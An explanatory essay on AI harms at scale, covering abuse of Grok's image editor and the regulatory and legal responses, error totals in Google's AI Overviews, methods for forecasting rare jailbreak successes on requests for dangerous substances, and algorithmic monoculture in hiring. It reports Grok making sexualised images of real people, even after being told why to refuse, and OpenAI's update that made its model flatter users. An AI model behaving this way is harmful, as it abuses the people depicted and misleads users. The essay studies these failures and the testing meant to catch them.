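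Much of the Grok case supports them. The same edit can be harmless when a woman requests it for her own holiday photo and abusive when a stranger requests it in her replies. The difference isn't visible in the picture, but X knew who had posted the photo and who was asking for the edit. The company could have used that information to let people edit only their own photos, or to send results privately until the person shown agreed. Limiting the tool to subscribers sharply reduced the number of images without any change to the model.

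The argument works less well for images that are harmful in every context, such as sexualised pictures of real children. A model that cannot or will not produce them is safer in any product. In the Reuters test, Grok was also given the relevant context but did not act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor call for defences mainly outside the model, which is compatible with some limits inside it. But the case shows that a provider should not leave out those limits just because they cannot prevent every misuse.

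### Regulators, courts and the company's defence

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting users. According to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026), Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nine months later, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) showed the case still open, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography.

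The UK's Online Safety Act covers AI-generated material that users share with each other or find through a search, but not everything a chatbot produces for one person. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app and website. In January it instead persuaded xAI to block images of real people in revealing clothing on both, and later to stop UK users from viewing or making pornography. Reuters' results from late January suggest that the first restriction initially worked badly, at least in some places. Since 6 February it has been a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

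The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission. The case was still undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Companies write these assessments themselves, so X could leave Grok out.

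The Commission had already fined X €120 million in late 2025, for misleading blue checkmarks rather than Grok's images. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging that fine with the US government's support. The Commission has fined only three companies under the act and argues that it needs careful proof because its decisions have to survive in court, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

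Virginia and Oregon filed the first US state lawsuits over the images in November 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. They accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safety, and Virginia calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". In January, women whose pictures Grok allegedly altered had proposed a class action in California. A judge refused in September to pause that case or move it to Texas, according to Konnath (2026) in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI has also sued the influencer Ashley St. Clair, who says Grok made explicit images of her, for bringing her case in New York. In October she failed to get xAI's lawsuit dismissed, according to Clough (2026) in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*.

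Minnesota went further and banned AI tools that turn real people's pictures into sexual images, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had waited so long, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*.

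xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" who deliberately broke its terms and worked around its safeguards. It says that it strengthened those safeguards quickly, reports offenders to the police when warranted and keeps adjusting its protections as users change their tactics. Some users probably did look for ways around the filters. But the Reuters reporters made plain requests and even explained why Grok should refuse, so circumvention cannot account for their results.

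The quickest changes came from public and political pressure. X introduced its first limit three days after Ofcom contacted it and its second six days later. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and several other governments were investigating. It is impossible to say which of these mattered most. Apple and Google, whose app store rules prohibit such apps, could also have acted quickly by removing Grok, but had not done so when CCDH published its count on 22 January. Grok had already posted more than four million images when X introduced the first limit. Almost 11 months later, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided whether X broke the law.

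An EU ban on AI nudifying tools took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess Grok's risks. Her objection is strong for pictures published on X in Europe, but in the UK, stricter enforcement of the Online Safety Act could not have dealt with pictures that users made in Grok's own app and did not share.

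## How the number of users changes the harm

Grok's image editor did so much damage partly because everyone on X could use it. A model that almost never fails may harm nobody in a trial with a few hundred people but harm thousands a day once a billion people use it. The number of users also affects what tests can find, whether people can get a second opinion and how quickly a developer notices a fault.

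### Small error rates and large totals

If people ask a model N questions, it answers a fraction p of them wrongly, and a fraction a of the wrong answers leads somebody to do something harmful, the expected number of harmful outcomes is

N × p × a.

N is very large for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that Google reports more than 2 billion users. The startup Oumi, working for The New York Times, estimated p by searching Google for the answers to 4,326 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* reports that the summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

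Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, applies an error rate of about one in ten to all of them and gets more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an AI summary, but Xu and colleagues found summaries on only 13.7% of the 55,393 popular searches they ran in March and April 2026. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, puts the total at up to 225 billion a year, which would be right if half of all searches produced a summary and 9% of those summaries were wrong. The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions.

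| Share of searches with a summary | Share of summaries that are wrong | Wrong summaries a year | Wrong summaries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 62 billion | 7 million |

Only the last row has a measured share of searches, and that share may be too low. Xu and colleagues used trending searches in the United States, half of which were about sport. Summaries appeared on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others, so the true share depends on how often people ask Google a question, which the study did not measure.

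The 9% error rate is also uncertain. Chance alone could shift it by only about 0.9 percentage points, but SimpleQA's factual questions are harder than most everyday searches. A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" and that the benchmark itself contained mistakes. Oumi also used AI to check the answers, and Google can produce different summaries for the same search seconds apart. Seven million wrong summaries an hour is therefore a rough estimate.

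A summary can also be partly wrong. Xu and colleagues divided the summaries they collected into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages that Google cited for it. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and disagreed with each other about another 1.4%. No cited page mentioned another 7.0%, though those claims could still be true. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the summaries. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the researchers could not read most social media pages and weather forecasts had often changed by the time they checked. If social media pages had supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would have fallen from 11% to about 5.3%.

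Neither study measured a, the share of wrong answers that leads to harm. If one wrong summary in 10,000 led someone to make a harmful mistake, the last row of the table would mean about 6 million such mistakes a year. If it were one in 10 million, there would be about 6,000. Most errors about sports results hurt nobody, but a single error about a drug dose could kill someone. Health summaries were among the best supported in the study, with 94.8% of their claims consistent with the cited pages.

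### Failures that tests are too small to find

AI Overviews fail often enough for a test of a few thousand questions to measure the rate. Many dangerous failures are much rarer. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

A model that fails on 0.03% of answers has about a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 test questions without a failure. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.03%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A model that fails at the 0.03% rate would still produce 300,000 failures in a billion answers.

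| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion answers at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But the limit can also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader missed half the failures, the limit after 10,000 clean trials would double to 0.06%.

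Running billions of trials is impractical, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to get more information from a small test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. A model that refuses a request in a single trial may still comply once in a thousand attempts. The researchers therefore estimated each prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did so once. They found that the probability for the riskiest prompt tends to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, then approximately

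−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts succeeds 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls by a third, from 3 to 2. The formula predicts that each further tenfold increase in prompts will reduce it by a third of its current value. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should succeed about 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. A test of 1,000 prompts can therefore indicate a serious weakness even if the model refused every prompt on the first attempt.

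Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, some with as few as 100 prompts, the figure was 72%. The average error in these tests was about fiftyfold (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are a safety concern because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

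In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled many complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These results do not yet cover deployment at full scale. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while popular models handle billions of prompts. The researchers also took the test prompts from the same source as the prompts whose risk they forecast, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt. Developers have to know which behaviour to look for, so a forecast of chemical weapons instructions would not have warned OpenAI about flattery.

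### Algorithmic monoculture

When many people rely on one model, they may make the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that monoculture can do damage even without an unusual event, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

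In an invented example, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same three candidates, one strong and two weak. Each firm's own recruiters rank the strong candidate first 60% of the time, while an algorithm shared by both firms does so 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, the recruiters and the algorithm are equally likely to rank the strong candidate second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate.

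| The firm uses | If the other firm uses its own recruiters | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both switch. One of them then hires the strong candidate 85% of the time, compared with 88% if both had kept their recruiters. When the algorithm gets the first choice wrong, the second firm has to choose from the same faulty ranking, while a separate team of recruiters would have another chance to notice the strong candidate. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, which in this example means ranking the strong candidate first more than 76% of the time.

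The loss here is small and may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But the same individuals can be rejected every time, even when the market fills its jobs with good people.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how much rejections fall on the same people. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. Suppose that three employers each reject half of the same applicants. If they decided independently, all three would reject 12.5% of the applicants. If they used the same algorithm with the same criteria, all three would reject 50%, four times as many. With ten employers, the shares would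 be 0.1% and 50%.

Employers' algorithms can fail the same people even when they are not identical. In experiments, training different models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. Building different systems on one large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the developer adapted it.

### How similar the models' mistakes are

Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some agreement above chance is expected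 because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The researchers then simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm used a language model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model and got the same ranking, 75% would get none.

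Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and 20 perfect recruiters would also agree with each other. The simulation let a popular applicant collect interviews at every firm. When Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job, a shared model gave successful applicants jobs they liked better on average, because those with several offers could choose between them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people who could send many applications. Firms did worse with a randomly chosen shared model, as the theory predicts. They did best with the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their tendency to agree.

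Similar mistakes also weaken the tests that developers run. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A developer that uses one model to write answers and a similar model to check them therefore catches fewer errors than it would if the two models' mistakes were independent.

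### Real applicants who failed everywhere

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues looked for repeated rejection among real applicants, using data on about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play short online games. Pymetrics built different models for different jobs, but it reused each person's game results for any application in the next 330 days. One poor performance could therefore count against someone at several employers.

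The models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average. If they had done so independently and at the same rate for every job, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have failed all four, but 10% did. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% failed all ten, though that was only about 20 people. The observed rates were still significantly higher than expected when the researchers used each job's actual rejection rate.

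The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so these results do not show that the models were wrong about anyone. Weak applicants would also fail repeatedly with separate human recruiters. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment, whose designers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were as common as independent decisions would produce. But the designers had made the applicants about equally appealing, which removed one ordinary reason for the same person to fail everywhere.

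Applicants could escape the pattern by applying more widely. The researchers had 495 of the models assess 939 real applicants, and 52 models recommended even the least successful person. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 jobs to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Totals across all employers also hid differences between racial groups. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants overall, a ratio well above the four-fifths mark below which US regulators may suspect discrimination. But in 10.6% of individual jobs, the ratio for Black applicants fell significantly below that mark. Language models may cause similar problems. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in these models to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

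### One update and many kinds of user

A company that changes a shared model changes it for everyone, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made its model flatter users. Suppose an update causes one serious failure in every 100,000 conversations and the product handles 500 million conversations a day. A full release would cause about 5,000 failures on the first day. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of finding none. If the company first released the update to 1% of users, about 50 failures would occur in a day, and the company could stop before the other 99% of users were affected. But it could do so only if it recognised the failures, and OpenAI's A/B test counted users' approval of flattery as a success.

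A large user base also includes people the developer never considered. If one user in 10 million has a medical condition that makes a common piece of advice dangerous, a panel of 10,000 testers has a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a product with a billion users has about 100. Some vulnerable groups are much larger, such as the million or more people a week who show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with ChatGPT.

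Many people may also ask about the same event at once. In Xu and colleagues' sample, Google showed summaries on 13.7% of searches overall, but on 32.1% on 2 April, when NASA launched the Artemis II mission. An error about a space mission does little damage, but errors during a similar surge in an election or an epidemic could mislead many people before anyone noticed.

Popular systems are also worth manipulating. Sims describes a BBC journalist who put false information in a blog post and found that Google repeated it the next day. Someone who fooled a single librarian would mislead only that library's visitors.

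### The benefits of central correction

A company that controls a shared model can also correct its mistakes for everyone. When Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the error rate in Oumi's test fell from 15% to 9%. If summaries appear on 13.7% of searches, that improvement would prevent about 41 billion wrong summaries a year. Users did not have to install or learn anything. An organisation with a thousand human advisers would have to retrain each of them, and some would keep their old habits.

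The upgrade made the answers more accurate, but it also spread a new weakness by making them harder to check. Mismatches between the summaries and the pages they cited rose from 37% of searches to 56%, according to Sims. A central correction therefore needs the same testing as any other update.

Wide use also makes rare faults easier to find. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations probably won't appear in a test of 10,000, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion. With that many examples, a developer can look for a common cause and write a test for it. This works best when users notice and report the failure, or when software can recognise it reliably. People who believe a false answer do not complain about it, and automatic searches for rare dangers produce many false alarms.

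A correction also comes too late for people who have already acted on a wrong answer, and it may never come. Obermeyer said many biased hospital algorithms were still in use years after his study.

### When wide deployment lowers total harm

People made mistakes before they had AI, so the number of AI errors alone cannot show whether a product has made things worse. It needs a comparison with what its users would otherwise have done. If a fraction r of the questions people ask an AI would otherwise have gone to an older source, and the two sources' errors are equally serious, the AI reduces the total number of errors when

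AI error rate < r × older source's error rate.

Suppose people ask an AI a billion questions and it gets 9% wrong, while an older source would get 12% wrong. If people would otherwise have taken every question to the older source, the AI reduces errors from 120 million to 90 million. If they would have taken only 70% there and not asked the rest, the older source would have made 84 million errors, so the AI adds 6 million. But it also correctly answers 273 million questions that people would not otherwise have asked. Whether the extra errors are worth it depends on how serious they are.

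Nobody has properly compared the answers in AI Overviews with those people would have found in ordinary search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi did not test this. Xu and colleagues did compare the sources. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the pages cited in the summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the first page. Social media and similar sites made up 14% of the cited pages and 50% of the ordinary results. But the top-ranked ordinary result scored slightly higher than the summary's sources, so someone who usually read only that page may have gained little. The scores also rate websites, not the accuracy of what a summary takes from them.

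In medicine, Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as a control group, so a wide release of those chatbots would probably not have reduced mistakes about when to seek care.

Human recruiters also have shared prejudices, but these vary between companies. In research cited by Bommasani and colleagues in 2022, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could sometimes do better by applying elsewhere. If a single algorithm replaced all the recruiters, it could reduce the average bias but make the remaining bias harder to avoid.

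A source that makes fewer errors in total can still leave some people worse off. Suppose that a million people each ask ten questions, and an older source gets a random 12% of the answers wrong. Most people receive at least one wrong answer, but almost nobody receives ten. A new model that is wrong only 9% of the time would reduce the total from 1.2 million errors to 900,000. But if it failed the same 9% of people every time, perhaps because they wrote in a dialect it misunderstood, 90,000 people would receive only wrong answers. The developer would need to measure errors for each group of users to find these people, who would need another source of help until the developer fixed the fault.
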